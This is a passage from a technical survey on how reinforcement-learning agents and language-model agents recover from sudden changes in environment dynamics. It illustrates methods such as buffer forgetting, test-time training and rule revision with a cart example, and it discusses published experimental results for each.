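The new system also failed when the target speed changed every 200 steps. The researchers suspect that it needs more time to revise its estimate, and they propose giving older transitions less weight. The formula above ignores the order of the transitions, so the cart's system would estimate a gain of 0.75 when half of its 20 transitions have been replaced, which is wrong for both regimes. But all the old transitions should be gone early in each 200-step interval, so training may also be part of the problem. The model learns from sequences of 50 steps, using one context inferred from the 20 steps before. With a change every 200 steps, at least a third of these 70-step stretches contain a change, so the context is wrong for some of the data.

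The changes in testing came from the same ranges as those in training, so the experiments show how well the system recognises familiar kinds of change. They don't include a case like the swapped wires. The experiments date from 2024 and used body measurements rather than images.

### Sequence models that adapt through their history

A sequence model can work without a separate encoder by taking the history of observations, actions and rewards directly as input and outputting the next action. Run and Ding call this in-context reinforcement learning if the model uses the history to improve its decisions while its weights stay fixed.

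One way to train such a model is algorithm distillation. Researchers record how an ordinary learning algorithm improves on many tasks, from its first attempts to skilled behaviour, and train the sequence model to predict each action from everything that came before. On a new task, the model can then improve in the same way. Another way is to train the model on histories that identify the task, paired with good actions for that task.

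One can test whether a model uses its history by giving it the same observation with two different histories. If the cart is 5 units from its target and past pushes moved it by their full size, the model should push by 5. If past pushes moved the cart by half their size, the model should push by 10. A model that pushes by 5 in both cases is not using its history.

Most experiments have tested something easier than a structural break. According to Run and Ding, many evaluations measure how well a model handles new tasks or whether a longer history helps. Work on lifelong and continual in-context learning deals directly with tasks that change over time. Some models can handle action sets of different sizes and meanings, but Run and Ding consider it a stricter test to change the actions while the history still contains the old ones. All the examples they cite for gradual drift come from other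 kinds of learning algorithm.

Results so far are encouraging but limited. Small transformers have adapted to changing gridworlds, which Run and Ding consider a proof of concept. Language models with fixed weights often need a summary of past results, or help from a separate algorithm, to explore reliably even in simple repeated choices. There are also proofs that transformers can improve a policy from the history they receive, but these proofs usually assume that the whole history comes from one stable kind of task, and a structural break violates that assumption. The field has no shared standard for reporting recovery after a change, which makes the methods hard to compare.

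### Old evidence in the context window

Stale data in its history can still mislead an agent with fixed weights. Suppose the cart's history holds 100 pushes of 1 from before the gain halved and 10 from after. A model that assumes a single gain has 50 units of evidence for b = 1 and only 5 for b = 0.5. It keeps using the old gain until the agent has made more than 100 new pushes. A longer context window can therefore slow recovery.

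Run and Ding describe several other ways in which old evidence misleads:

- A model trained to imitate success copies old actions that earned high rewards, even though they no longer work.
- A system that searches its memory for similar situations finds episodes that look right but come from another regime. The cart's position and target look the same whatever its gain is.
- A summary leaves out the few transitions that reveal the change. Over the 110 pushes above, the average gain is about 0.95, which hides the break almost completely.
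- If the actions themselves have changed meaning, the model may have the right plan but carry it out with the wrong actions.

A short window avoids some of these problems. If the cart keeps only its last 20 pushes of 1, it switches to the right gain after about 11 new pushes. But with so few pushes, noise makes it choose the wrong gain about 1% of the time even when nothing has changed.

A better solution is to use inference that allows for changes in the gain, as Bayesian online changepoint detection does. If the agent assumes one switch every 1,000 steps on average, the odds of the other gain never fall much below 1 in 1,000, however long the old regime has lasted. If the gain then halves and each movement equals its expected value, the agent favours b = 0.5 after 12 pushes of 1 or 4 pushes of 2. A sequence model could learn to do something similar, but only if its training histories include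 breaks after which the old evidence misleads.

Run and Ding propose measuring the damage from stale evidence with paired tests. The model makes the same decision twice after a change, once with only valid evidence and once with stale evidence added. In the cart example, with only the 10 new pushes, the agent would usually infer the right gain and reach a target 5 units away in one step. With the 100 old pushes added, it would stop 2.5 units short. Without this comparison, a slow recovery could also mean that the model can't use its history.

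### Learning to learn from a few gradient steps

Meta-learning for fast gradient updates prepares an agent to change its weights quickly. A well-known method, MAML, trains on many tasks to find starting weights θ from which one or a few updates on new data are enough:

θ′ = θ − α · (gradient of the error on the new data),

where α is the step size. A model that infers the context would leave θ unchanged and use the new data as input instead.

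Suppose the cart's model predicts d = θ·a and starts from θ = 0.75, halfway between the two known gains. The loss is half the mean squared error, every push is 1, α is 0.8, and we ignore noise. If the true gain is 0.5, one update gives θ′ = 0.55. If the wires are swapped, it gives −0.65, which at least has the right sign. The agent that chose between two known gains could never reach that answer.

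But the update relies on the new data resembling the training data. With pushes of 2, the gradient is four times as large. If the true gain is 0.5, the same step size moves the agent's estimate from 0.75 to −0.05, which would mean that its motor runs slowly backwards. For the agent with two known gains, larger pushes only made the inference faster. In a neural network, an update can also cause catastrophic forgetting.

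### When an old regime returns

Inferring the context helps most clearly when regimes recur. An agent that updates its weights for the icy floor has to update them again in spring, unless it kept a copy of the old ones. The agent with two known gains needs about 12 pushes of size 1 to identify the current gain after each change, in either direction. It would need 100 such pushes to estimate the gain from scratch with a standard error of 0.05. The difference would probably be much larger for a neural network, where the alternative is to retrain thousands of weights rather than estimate a single number.

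The amount of history the agent has to keep depends on whether its training covered the regime. If it trained on ice, the weights already contain the icy dynamics, so it can delete last winter's transitions and recognise ice again from a few new pushes. If it first encountered ice after deployment and its weights are fixed, those transitions are the only record of how the cart behaves on ice, so it has to store them and retrieve them the next winter.

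Run and Ding recommend tests in which the regime changes and then changes back, because an agent that uses only recent evidence can do well in a test with a single change.

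## Retraining after a break and choosing which data to keep

An agent with fixed weights can only recognise dynamics that resemble those it was trained on. If someone swaps the cart's wires for the first time, the agent has to retrain its model and decide which past transitions to train on. Transitions from before the swap may no longer match how the cart behaves, but a model trained on only a few transitions from after it is also inaccurate.

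### When old data still help

Suppose the agent wants to estimate the cart's average movement on flat ground after a push of 1. It has n_o movements from before the break and n_n from after it. The noise has standard deviation σ, and the break changed the true average by δ. If the agent discards the old data, its expected squared error is σ²/n_n. If it pools all the data, it averages out more noise, but the old data bias the estimate. The expected squared error is then

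(n_o·δ / (n_o + n_n))² + σ²/(n_o + n_n).

Pooling is better if this is smaller than σ²/n_n, which simplifies to

δ² < σ²(1/n_o + 1/n_n).

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the old and new averages. Pooling is therefore better when the change is smaller than the typical error in measuring it.

Suppose the agent has data from 10,000 old pushes of size 1, and σ is 0.5 as before. If the gain falls by 0.5, discarding the old data is better from the second new push onward. If the gain falls by 0.02, pooling the old and new data is better until the agent has about 667 new pushes.

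The agent can also give the old average a weight w and the new average a weight 1 − w. The best weight is

w = (σ²/n_n) / (δ² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_n).

| New pushes | Best weight on old data if the gain falls by 0.5 | Best weight if it falls by 0.02 | Weight under pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 9% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 85% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% | 91% |

After the small drop, pooling the old and new data works as well as discarding the old data when there are about 667 new pushes. At that point, the best weight for the estimate from the old data is 47%, which nearly halves the expected squared error compared with either method.

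Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived weights of this kind for economic forecasts. After an abrupt break, the best weights are constant within each regime and differ only between regimes. If the parameters change continuously, the best weights fall roughly exponentially with the age of the observation.

The formula requires δ, which the agent has to estimate from the same data. After 10 new pushes, the difference between the old and new averages has a standard error of 0.16, so the agent can't tell a drop of 0.02 from no change. Noise also inflates the squared difference, which averages about 0.025 after a drop of 0.02, more than 60 times the true δ². An agent that used this value would give the old data a weight of 50% instead of 98%.

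The agent may not know exactly when the break happened either, so Pesaran and colleagues also propose weights that are robust to uncertainty about the break. According to *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024), there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window or the weights. One option in the paper is to average forecasts that discount older data at different rates. Each observation gets 96% to 99% of the weight of the next one, which gives an effective memory of about 49 to 199 observations. However, forecasts based on short windows did badly during the financial crisis because the windows contained no earlier turbulence.

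Another approach is to check whether a longer window gives a noticeably different estimate. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 250 observations from before a break and 250 from after it. The method compares the average of all 500 with the average of the latest 250, and rejects the longer window if the squared difference exceeds a threshold. For the cart, this squared difference would be about 0.06 if the gain halved and 0.0001 if it fell by 0.02, while noise alone contributes 0.0005 on average. With a threshold of 0.002, the agent would discard the old data after the large drop and usually keep them after the small one, which is correct in both cases by the rule above.

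Larger models need to keep training on old data for longer after a break. In *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, Brock and Nagler (2026) split a model's error into a learning error from having too little data and a drift error from using old data. Their bound on the drift error grows with the square of both the size of the change and the old data's share of the training window. The learning error grows with the model's complexity.

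For a linear model with p coefficients, the pooling rule becomes δ² < pσ²(1/n_o + 1/n_n), where δ² is now the average squared change in the correct predictions, assuming that the inputs keep the same distribution. Suppose a break shifts the correct predictions by 0.1 units and the agent has 10,000 old transitions. Discarding the old transitions becomes better than pooling after about 25 new ones for a model with one coefficient, but only after about 2,500 for a model with 80. Brock and Nagler also cover neural networks, but an agent can't calculate the best window from their bounds because the bounds contain unknown constants.

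### Clearing the buffer after an alarm

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* tests the simple response of discarding most of the old data as soon as a detector reports a break. Its agent, CAWM, is based on DreamerV3, which predicts its next latent state at each step and then corrects the prediction using the new observation. The detector applies a cumulative-sum test to the average size of these corrections during training. It takes a reading every 100 frames and compares it with the mean and standard deviation of 100 earlier readings, leaving out the latest few. The slack is 0.5 and the alarm level is 8, as in the cart's test.

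After an alarm, CAWM caps its replay buffer at 10,000 transitions, deleting the oldest of the roughly 150,000 it held. The networks keep their weights and continue training. At first, nearly all of the remaining transitions predate the change, but new ones replace them within about 10,000 frames. In the cart example, if the buffer were capped this way after the gain halved, the fitted gain would reach 0.75 after 5,000 new steps, compared with 75,000 steps for a buffer capped at 150,000 transitions.

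The experiments used a simulated two-legged walker. After 150,000 frames of training, three copies of the agent continued from the same checkpoint and met the same change in dynamics:

- The passive agent kept its full buffer and continued training.
- CAWM reduced its buffer.
- The third agent "respawned" its model. It reset the networks that predict the dynamics and other outputs to random weights, but kept its encoder and policy.

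Respawning imitates how MBCD, the detector with a bank of models, starts a new model for an unfamiliar regime. Unlike MBCD, the third agent did not store its old model for later use.

One change doubled gravity, and the other halved the gain of the motors. The table shows the average return over three runs.

| Change | Frames after the change | Passive | Respawn | CAWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
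| | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| | All 90,000 | 260 | 351 | 414 |
| Motor gain halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |
| | All 90,000 | 173 | 354 | 404 |

CAWM did much better than the passive agent throughout. Its advantage over respawning was clear only in the first 30,000 frames, while the respawned model was learning the dynamics from scratch. After that, the difference was too small and variable to show that CAWM was better.

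It isn't clear which data the respawned model trained on. The paper describes respawning as a replacement for forgetting, which suggests that the old data stayed in the buffer. But it also says the two responses differ only in whether they discard the learned dynamics, which suggests that they treat the old data the same way. If the old data stayed, the new network reached about 440 with a buffer like the one with which the passive agent reached only 256 or 173. Stale data alone would then not explain the passive agent's failure. Part of the problem might be that a network becomes less able to learn after long training.

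In these comparisons, the agents responded at the known time of the change. A separate test used the detector instead, but only for doubled gravity. The alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change in three runs, and CAWM then beat the passive agent by about 203 points in the last 60,000 frames, the same margin as with the known time. There were no false alarms before the change, but the resumed runs had only about 400 detector readings each in that period, so they are weak evidence about how often false alarms would occur in long use.

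Forgetting was harmful after a milder change. When gravity rose by 50% instead of doubling, the passive agent recovered to about 900, its return before the change, while CAWM levelled off at about 716. Under the pooling rule, old data remain useful after a small change, which may explain the gap. The smaller buffer may also have contributed. The paper mentions no later increase in its size, so CAWM probably kept training on only its latest 10,000 transitions. An agent could instead delete the stale data once and then let the buffer grow again.

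Even after the larger changes, CAWM recovered only about half of its former return. The experiments include no agent trained from the start under doubled gravity or with weak motors, so they don't show how much more CAWM could have regained. They also cover only one task, and all three runs for each change started from the same checkpoint. The paper proposes scaling the amount of forgetting to the size of the change and comparing CAWM with a buffer that favours recent data.

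### Forgetting only nearby data

CAWM deletes transitions by age alone, so its buffer can lose all data from places the agent hasn't visited recently. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, delete old transitions only where the agent has new ones. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent first acts at random and trains a network that turns each state into a vector. States one action apart get similar vectors, and other states get more distant ones. The network then stays fixed.
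2. When a new transition arrives, the agent finds all stored transitions that started within a set distance of it.
3. If this neighbourhood is full, the agent deletes the oldest transition in it.
4. The agent adds the new transition.

The method needs no changepoint detector, because it refreshes every place the agent visits whether or not anything has changed.

The researchers tested local forgetting on the Local Change Adaptation tests described earlier, in which the reward at one goal falls while the agent can't leave the area around that goal. With local forgetting, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted on both a car-and-hill task and a small gridworld. The same agent did not adapt lastingly with an ordinary buffer of any size. On the car task, local forgetting needed to store about 30,000 transitions, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer.

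In the gridworld, the agent adapted briefly with each of the two largest ordinary buffers, but its performance then declined. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute the decline to the buffers eventually losing their data from the rest of the grid. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two buffers was large enough to keep everything.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted with local forgetting. DreamerV2 then correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at the changed goal. With a large ordinary buffer it predicted about 2.5, and with a small one it forgot the reward at the other goal. These agents train on sequences, so instead of deleting single transitions, the method keeps the old sequences but stops using their outdated rewards for training. The model can still learn from the old movements, so this version would need to be modified to handle a change in dynamics.

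All of these tests changed only the reward. Local forgetting is less suitable for a weakened motor, because this local change in the causal graph affects the cart everywhere. Suppose the buffer holds 5,000 transitions from flat ground and 5,000 from hills, and the gain falls from 1 to 0.5 while the cart is on flat ground. After 5,000 new pushes, local forgetting has replaced all the flat-ground data but kept all the hill data, which are now stale. A model with a single gain would learn 0.75, which is wrong on both terrains. A model with a separate gain for hills would still use 1 there. Correcting that error would require returning to the hills or using a model in which one motor mechanism applies to both terrains.

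A change in dynamics can also alter which states are close together. If a shortcut opens between two rooms, places that were many actions apart are now only a few apart. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that the distance network would then need to keep learning too.

### Retraining only the predictor

If the dynamics change but the camera still works, an agent with a joint-embedding model may be able to keep the encoder, which turns images into vectors, and retrain only the predictor, which predicts the next vector. Zhang and colleagues' method, JEPA-TTT, does this. Because the encoder stays fixed, the predictor's targets don't change during training. The part that scores predicted states also stays fixed, since the task is the same. The agent therefore needs no rewards after the change, only its own images and actions.

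The experiments covered eight changes, two in each of four simulated tasks. For example, one change rotated every command by 90°, and another delayed a robot arm's commands and sent them to the wrong axes. The rise in the mean score from 0.267 to 0.678, mentioned earlier, uses the best of ten evaluations over 500 episodes, so it is somewhat optimistic. The average over the whole period was 0.571.

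Recovery varied widely between tasks, although it looks complete when compared with the models' average score of 0.679 before the changes. On the block-pushing task, the score was 0.27 before the changes and reached 0.49 and 0.62 after them. On the task with a two-jointed arm, the score had been almost 1, and JEPA-TTT recovered only to 0.76 and 0.69. A better recovery was possible on the arm task, since a model trained from scratch on 3,000 episodes of the new dynamics scored almost 1.

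Keeping the updated weights from one episode to the next mattered much more than keeping old data. In one comparison, the mean best score was 0.729 when the agent kept its weights and 0.289 when it restored the original ones before every episode. Both versions made the same number of updates and trained only on data from the current episode. In another, sampling from a growing buffer gave a best score of 0.678, and using each piece of data only once gave 0.671.

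The growing buffer contained no stale data because it started empty after the change. If the dynamics changed again after 500 episodes, the buffer would be full of transitions from the previous regime, and the agent would need about 500 more episodes before half of its data were new.

### Starting again in every episode

AdaJEPA (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) adapts within a single episode. After each planned block of actions, it takes one training step on the five most recent transitions and then plans again. By default, it updates only the last layers of the encoder and the predictor, which adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per plan. At the end of the episode, it restores the original weights and empties the transition buffer.

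In the cart example, resetting the model before each episode hurts while the motor stays weak but helps once it is repaired. Suppose the model starts with a gain of 1, each push is 1, and each update corrects 10% of the error in the gain. If the true gain has halved, an episode of ten noiseless pushes brings the estimate down to 0.67. An agent that resets will start every episode at 1 and end it at 0.67, while an agent that keeps its weights reaches 0.503 after five episodes. If the motor is then repaired, the resetting agent has the correct gain immediately. The other agent starts its next episode with a gain of about 0.5 and reaches only 0.83 by the end.

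Zhang and colleagues tested AdaJEPA on permanent changes, where it averaged 0.297, barely above the unadapted model's 0.267. In three of the four tasks, it could make only about ten updates before each reset. They also removed the goal image that AdaJEPA normally uses for planning, so this wasn't a test of its original design.

Wang and colleagues found larger gains in their own tests. With one of their two planners, AdaJEPA raised success in mazes with unfamiliar layouts from 53% to 66%, and to 79% when it updated the predictor's first layer instead of its last. When mass or damping changed, AdaJEPA raised success by only 0 to 6 percentage points, but the unadapted model already succeeded in 76% to 82% of these episodes.

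Updating only the predictor worked about as well as other choices when the agent had to push objects with unfamiliar shapes. It worked less well after changes to the images or the maze layout. It therefore helps to identify the kind of change before choosing which layers to update.

AdaJEPA also helped when nothing had changed. A model trained on only 1,000 recordings of one shape succeeded in 28% of tests on that shape without adaptation and 61% with it. Some of the gains in these experiments may therefore come from making up for limited training rather than recovering from a change.

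### Small corrections around a fixed model

An agent can learn a small correction and leave the model's original weights unchanged. For example, if the cart's model predicts d = a and the gain has halved, the agent can halve the push before giving it to the model. If a steady headwind takes 1 unit off every movement, the agent can subtract 1 from the model's prediction.

*Sandwich-Residuals* (Soni, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) places such corrections on both sides of a fixed predictor. Those before the predictor adjust the image vector and the action, and those after it adjust the predicted state. The corrections start at or near zero, so the agent initially behaves as it did without them. Together they have about 99,500 parameters, whereas AdaJEPA updates 3.7 to 9.9 million in the same models. Like AdaJEPA, the method trains on the five latest transitions and resets after each episode.

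Across 21 test conditions, the unadapted model succeeded 49.2% of the time and Sandwich-Residuals 65.0%. Two versions of AdaJEPA scored 63.4% and 68.2%. Sandwich-Residuals did best when strong damping slowed an agent in a maze, where its corrections raised success from 46% to 66%, compared with 59% for the better version of AdaJEPA. When the agent became ten times denser, the corrections raised success only from 38% to 40%. Six of the 21 conditions were unchanged from training, so the overall averages do not measure recovery alone.

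Removing some of the corrections showed that different changes need different corrections. In the maze with both blurred images and strong damping, the corrections after the predictor worked almost as well alone (64% success) as the full set did (66%). In the pushing task with both blur and a changed controller, success fell from 88% to 71% when only the corrections before the predictor were removed, and to 72% when only those after it were removed.

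The evidence from a more realistic robot-arm simulation is weak. The corrections raised average success from 58.7% to 60.0%, a difference smaller than its standard error. Small corrections also save less computation than their size suggests, because training corrections placed before the predictor still requires calculating gradients through the whole predictor.

### Faulty sensors and returning regimes

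All three methods for joint-embedding models learn from prediction errors, which may not reveal a sensor fault. Suppose someone knocks the cart's position sensor so that it always reads 1 unit too low. Each push still changes the reading by the usual amount, so after the reading's initial jump, the predictions are as accurate as before. JEPA-TTT would have no new error to learn from, but the cart would stop 1 unit past its target because the part of the system that scores states still relies on the old readings.

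AdaJEPA and Sandwich-Residuals plan towards a goal image. If the same faulty sensor recorded both the goal and the current image, the errors in the two images cancel. Soni and colleagues altered the goal images in the same way as the agent's other images, so their tests don't cover a camera that develops a fault after the goal was recorded. CAWM continues to receive rewards and train its whole model, so it could in principle relearn what the readings mean, but its experiments never changed the sensors.

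Later corrections can't restore information that the encoder has lost. With the movable block coloured red, the unadapted model succeeded in 14% of episodes, and every adapted version did slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model uses colour to tell the block from the similar-looking fixed marker.

If an old regime returns, CAWM may have to relearn it, because it has deleted the old data and its continued training may have overwritten the old dynamics. Zhang and colleagues warn of the same overwriting risk for JEPA-TTT but did not test it. AdaJEPA and Sandwich-Residuals automatically return to their original model between episodes, which helps if the original regime comes back. But if the cart first ran on ice after deployment, they would have to adapt to ice again in every episode.

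An agent can avoid some of this loss by moving old transitions to an archive instead of deleting them. It could also save a copy of its model for each regime, as MBCD does. Small corrections would need little storage, because 99,500 parameters take up about 0.4 megabytes at standard precision. The agent would still have to recognise which corrections to load. Soni and colleagues do not yet keep corrections even from one episode to the next, and leave this to future work.

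## Language-model agents that revise written rules

Retraining a neural world model after a structural break can cause catastrophic forgetting. A model that stores its dynamics as separate written rules can avoid this. If a building's owner assigns a door to a different button, the agent can replace its rule about that button without changing its rules about the lifts and lights. The agent still has to decide when a surprising outcome justifies changing a rule, and how widely the new rule applies.

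### WorldCloner: one contradiction changes a rule

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduced WorldCloner, which changes a rule as soon as an observation contradicts it. WorldCloner doesn't use a language model. Each rule consists of a range of states, an action and an effect, defined as the difference between the next state and the current one.

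Suppose the cart moves without noise along a corridor marked in whole units. WorldCloner has learned that a push of 2 from any position between 2 and 8 moves the cart forward 2 units. The next transition can lead to one of four updates:

1. The push works from position 4. The rule already covers this, so WorldCloner changes nothing.
2. The push works from position 9. WorldCloner widens the rule's range to 2–9.
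3. The push fails at position 5 because the wheels spin on a patch of oil. WorldCloner splits the range around position 5 and adds a rule that a push of 2 from there has no effect.
4. The agent tries a push of 3 for the first time. WorldCloner adds a rule that covers only that push from that position.

Each update uses only the latest transition, so old transitions can't outvote new ones as they do in a large replay buffer.

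The agent also treats a contradiction as a sign that its environment has changed. The policy is still a neural network, so it needs retraining. WorldCloner uses the revised rules to simulate transitions, then trains the policy on a mixture of simulated and real ones. In one of the test gridworlds, a door that used to open with a yellow key now requires a blue one. In another, lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to walk on. Balloch and colleagues report that WorldCloner adapted its policy with fewer updates and fewer real interactions than agents with a neural world model or no world model.

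A single contradiction can fully correct a narrow rule but only part of a broad one. If the rule about the yellow key covers only the square in front of the door, one failed attempt removes it. But if the cart's gain halves, a push from position 5 corrects the rule only at that position, and WorldCloner still predicts the full movement elsewhere until further pushes widen the new rule.

Chance outcomes, such as a lock that sometimes sticks, are harder to handle. The paper explains that several rules with the same conditions but different effects can represent them. However, the update procedure splits a rule whenever the expected effect doesn't appear, so it could treat one failed turn of the key as a change in the lock.

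### EvoBelief: testing a rule before using it

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, require more evidence before an agent relies on a rule. Their system, also called EvoBelief, works alongside a language model whose weights stay fixed. It writes each rule in the form

C ∧ A ⇒ Y,

which means that if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, outcome Y follows. For example, if a door is locked and the agent is holding the blue key, toggling the door opens it.

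EvoBelief proposes a rule when an outcome contradicts a prediction, or when the agent's next decision depends on missing information. One surprise can have several explanations. If the blue key opens a door, perhaps only the blue key works, or perhaps any key would have. EvoBelief keeps both hypotheses and looks for a test that would distinguish them, such as trying the green key.

Before a test begins, EvoBelief records what each hypothesis predicts and which outcomes would count for or against it. A result can also be inconclusive, for instance if the agent dropped the key before toggling the door, so the condition being tested never held. Setting these criteria in advance makes it harder to explain away a failed test.

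When tasks come in many episodes, the agent can use a rule for predictions and plans only after the rule meets these thresholds:

- The rule has support from at least two episodes.
- The support involves at least two sets of objects, such as two different mugs for a rule about cooling.
- At least one supporting case is independent of any decision that the rule itself influenced.

The event that suggested a rule is not enough to establish it, and several readings from one experiment count as one test. In a task that consists of a single long episode, one successful test is enough if the agent recorded its prediction beforehand.

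Later evidence can reverse this decision. Suppose the rule "the blue key opens the door" has support from rooms 1 and 2 but fails in room 3. EvoBelief narrows the rule to rooms 1 and 2. If the rule then fails in room 2, its remaining support no longer meets the thresholds, so EvoBelief demotes it. The agent stops planning with the rule, but EvoBelief keeps the evidence, and new support can restore the rule. EvoBelief retires a rule only when repeated contradictions leave it with no support.

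An agent can discard a correct rule when a hidden condition makes an observation seem to contradict it. In a plant-growing task, an early version of EvoBelief retired a correct rule about soil nutrients because it hadn't allowed for the fact that growth also required a seed in the ground. The agent couldn't see whether a plot contained one.

In the experiments with changing rules, ordinary program code, rather than the language model, derived the rules from recorded transitions, scheduled the tests and planned with the results. The language model proposed actions without reading the rules, and the code replaced its proposal when a validated plan specified a different action. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about how well a language model would revise rules by itself.

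### The silent key switch

Wang and colleagues used MiniGrid, a collection of simple gridworlds, to test recovery from a structural break. The agent had 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matched the door but never opened it. The blue key worked in episodes 1 to 20 and the green key in episodes 21 to 40, but the agent was not told about the switch.

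The task came in three versions. MG-R had no other hidden rule. In MG-C, the agent could lift the box only with empty hands and the door shut, so it had to close the door it had just opened. In MG-M, the key only unlocked the door, and the agent had to toggle the door again with empty hands to open it.

The comparison included a "frozen" agent, which had no learned rules, and WorldEvolver, another system from 2026. WorldEvolver updates its knowledge when predictions fail, using a memory of past transitions and general facts. All three agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 60 episodes that succeeded.

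| Agent | MG-C before | MG-C after | MG-M before | MG-M after | MG-R before | MG-R after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| WorldEvolver | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| EvoBelief | 61.7 | 95.0 | 78.3 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 78.3 |

The agents that scored 0% after the switch had succeeded in at most one of 60 episodes before it, so their scores don't show a failure to adapt. On MG-C and MG-M, the table mainly shows which agents could learn the hidden rules at all. MG-R is a better test of recovery because every agent sometimes succeeded before the switch. EvoBelief's success rate fell by only 5 percentage points there, and the frozen agent's didn't fall because it had never learned which key worked.

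The MG-C and MG-M scores come from random seeds that the researchers had used while building the system. On three new seeds, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of episodes across these two versions, compared with 1.3% for the frozen agent. When the researchers also swapped the names of all colours and rooms, the figures were 80.8% and 7.1%, so EvoBelief wasn't relying on particular names. Neither test included WorldEvolver.

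The frozen agent is a weak baseline because it has no memory of earlier episodes. A fairer comparison would give the language model a plain record of them. Wang and colleagues did this on ALFWorld's household tasks, whose rules don't change, but not on MiniGrid. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a memory of past transitions raised the frozen agent's success from 42.5% to 57.5% and reduced EvoBelief's lead from 23.9 to 11.2 percentage points.

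In a closer comparison on ALFWorld, with both agents using GPT-5.4 and the same added memory, EvoBelief succeeded in 76.9% of tasks and WorldEvolver in 72.4%. This difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −3.0 to 12.7 percentage points. Each agent had one attempt per task, whereas WorldEvolver's original evaluation counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

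### Why success can rise after a break

EvoBelief did better on MG-C after the switch because it started the first 20 episodes with no rules. Across three runs, it failed in 23 of the 60 episodes before the switch, and it used many early episodes for experiments. When the key changed, the rules about empty hands and the closed door still held, so the agent had to replace only its rule about the key. It failed in three of the 60 episodes after the switch.

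The results on MG-R fit this explanation. The key was the only hidden rule there, so less knowledge carried over, and success fell slightly instead of rising. If an agent is still learning before a break, its average performance over the whole period before the break can therefore be a poor baseline, and its performance just before the break is a better one.

One of the MG-C runs shows this recovery. In episode 5, EvoBelief validated a rule that holding the blue key and toggling the door opens it. It retired the rule within three decisions because the rule ignored whether the door was locked. A more specific rule from episode 6 then guided every plan until the switch. After the switch, that rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, which led EvoBelief to stop counting the old evidence. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, using experiments and the language model's own proposals. In episode 26,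 an experiment validated the rule for the green key.

### What happens without tests or confirmation

Wang and colleagues removed parts of EvoBelief to see which mattered. The table combines MG-C and MG-M, with 240 episodes per row. The two seed sets differ in difficulty, so each reduced version should be compared with the full system on the same set.

| Seeds | Version | Before (%) | After (%) | Overall (%) |
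|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Full system | 70.0 | 88.3 | 79.2 |
| Development | No learned rules | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Development | No experiments | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Separate | Full system | 61.7 | 77.5 | 69.6 |
| Separate | Rules learned but never used | 50.0 | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| Separate | No confirmation required | 66.7 | 70.0 | 68.3 |

Without experiments, the agent almost never succeeded, because ordinary play didn't produce enough independent evidence to establish the critical rules. But an agent that ran experiments without acting on its rules still succeeded 57.1% of the time, because experiments such as picking up the working key and opening the door often moved it towards the goal. Much of EvoBelief's success may therefore come from better exploration.

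The confirmation requirement made no clear difference. Letting the agent use a rule after a single supporting case led to three fewer successes overall in 240 episodes. Wang and colleagues report this as a null result and point out that MiniGrid is deterministic. An action that has worked once works every time under the same conditions, so a second success adds little evidence for the rule.

Confirmation should matter more when a false rule can pass a test by coincidence. If a false rule has a 10% chance of passing one test, it has only a 1% chance of passing two independent tests. Causal Compose was vulnerable to such coincidences because it kept a connection after a single match. Results from MiniGrid can't show how much confirmation helps when coincidences are possible.

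Experiments also helped when the rules were equations. In a simulated reactor laboratory, agents had to work out how a crystal's measured property determines a reactor's resonance frequency. EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 standard tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the other agents completed none. When the researchers gave EvoBelief a law learned on other tasks and prevented it from experimenting, it identified the right property but never the right coefficients, and it completed none of 10 tasks. Similarly, an agent can know that the cart's movement depends on the push without knowing the current gain.

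### Explicit behavioural models

In *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026) evaluate each proposed edit by its effect on the whole agent, whereas EvoBelief evaluates each rule by the evidence for it. Their explicit symbolic behavioural model contains definitions of facts such as "an enemy is near", weighted rules for choosing actions, short routines and a memory of mechanisms, which predicts how objects, rewards and lives change after an action. A language model proposes edits to this model, but once finished, it chooses actions from its own rules.

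After each round of play, the system looks for mistakes in two ways. It asks questions about the game and checks whether the model's stored evidence supports the answers. It also saves a moment in the game, chooses a short sequence of actions and runs it in both the real game and the mechanism memory. Any difference between the two results shows which mechanism needs repair.

The system scores each edited model on four measures: game score, accuracy on the questions, prediction of recorded transitions and prediction of these new tests. Let ΔV_j be the change in measure j. The default rule accepts an edit if

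ΔV_j ≥ τ_j for at least one measure, and ΔV_k ≥ −ρ_k for every measure,

where τ_j is the required improvement and ρ_k the largest loss allowed. Suppose an edit corrects the cart's gain and raises accuracy on the new tests from 60% to 90%, but the score stays the same because replanning had hidden the error. The system can accept this edit, whereas a method that considers only the score would see no reason to.

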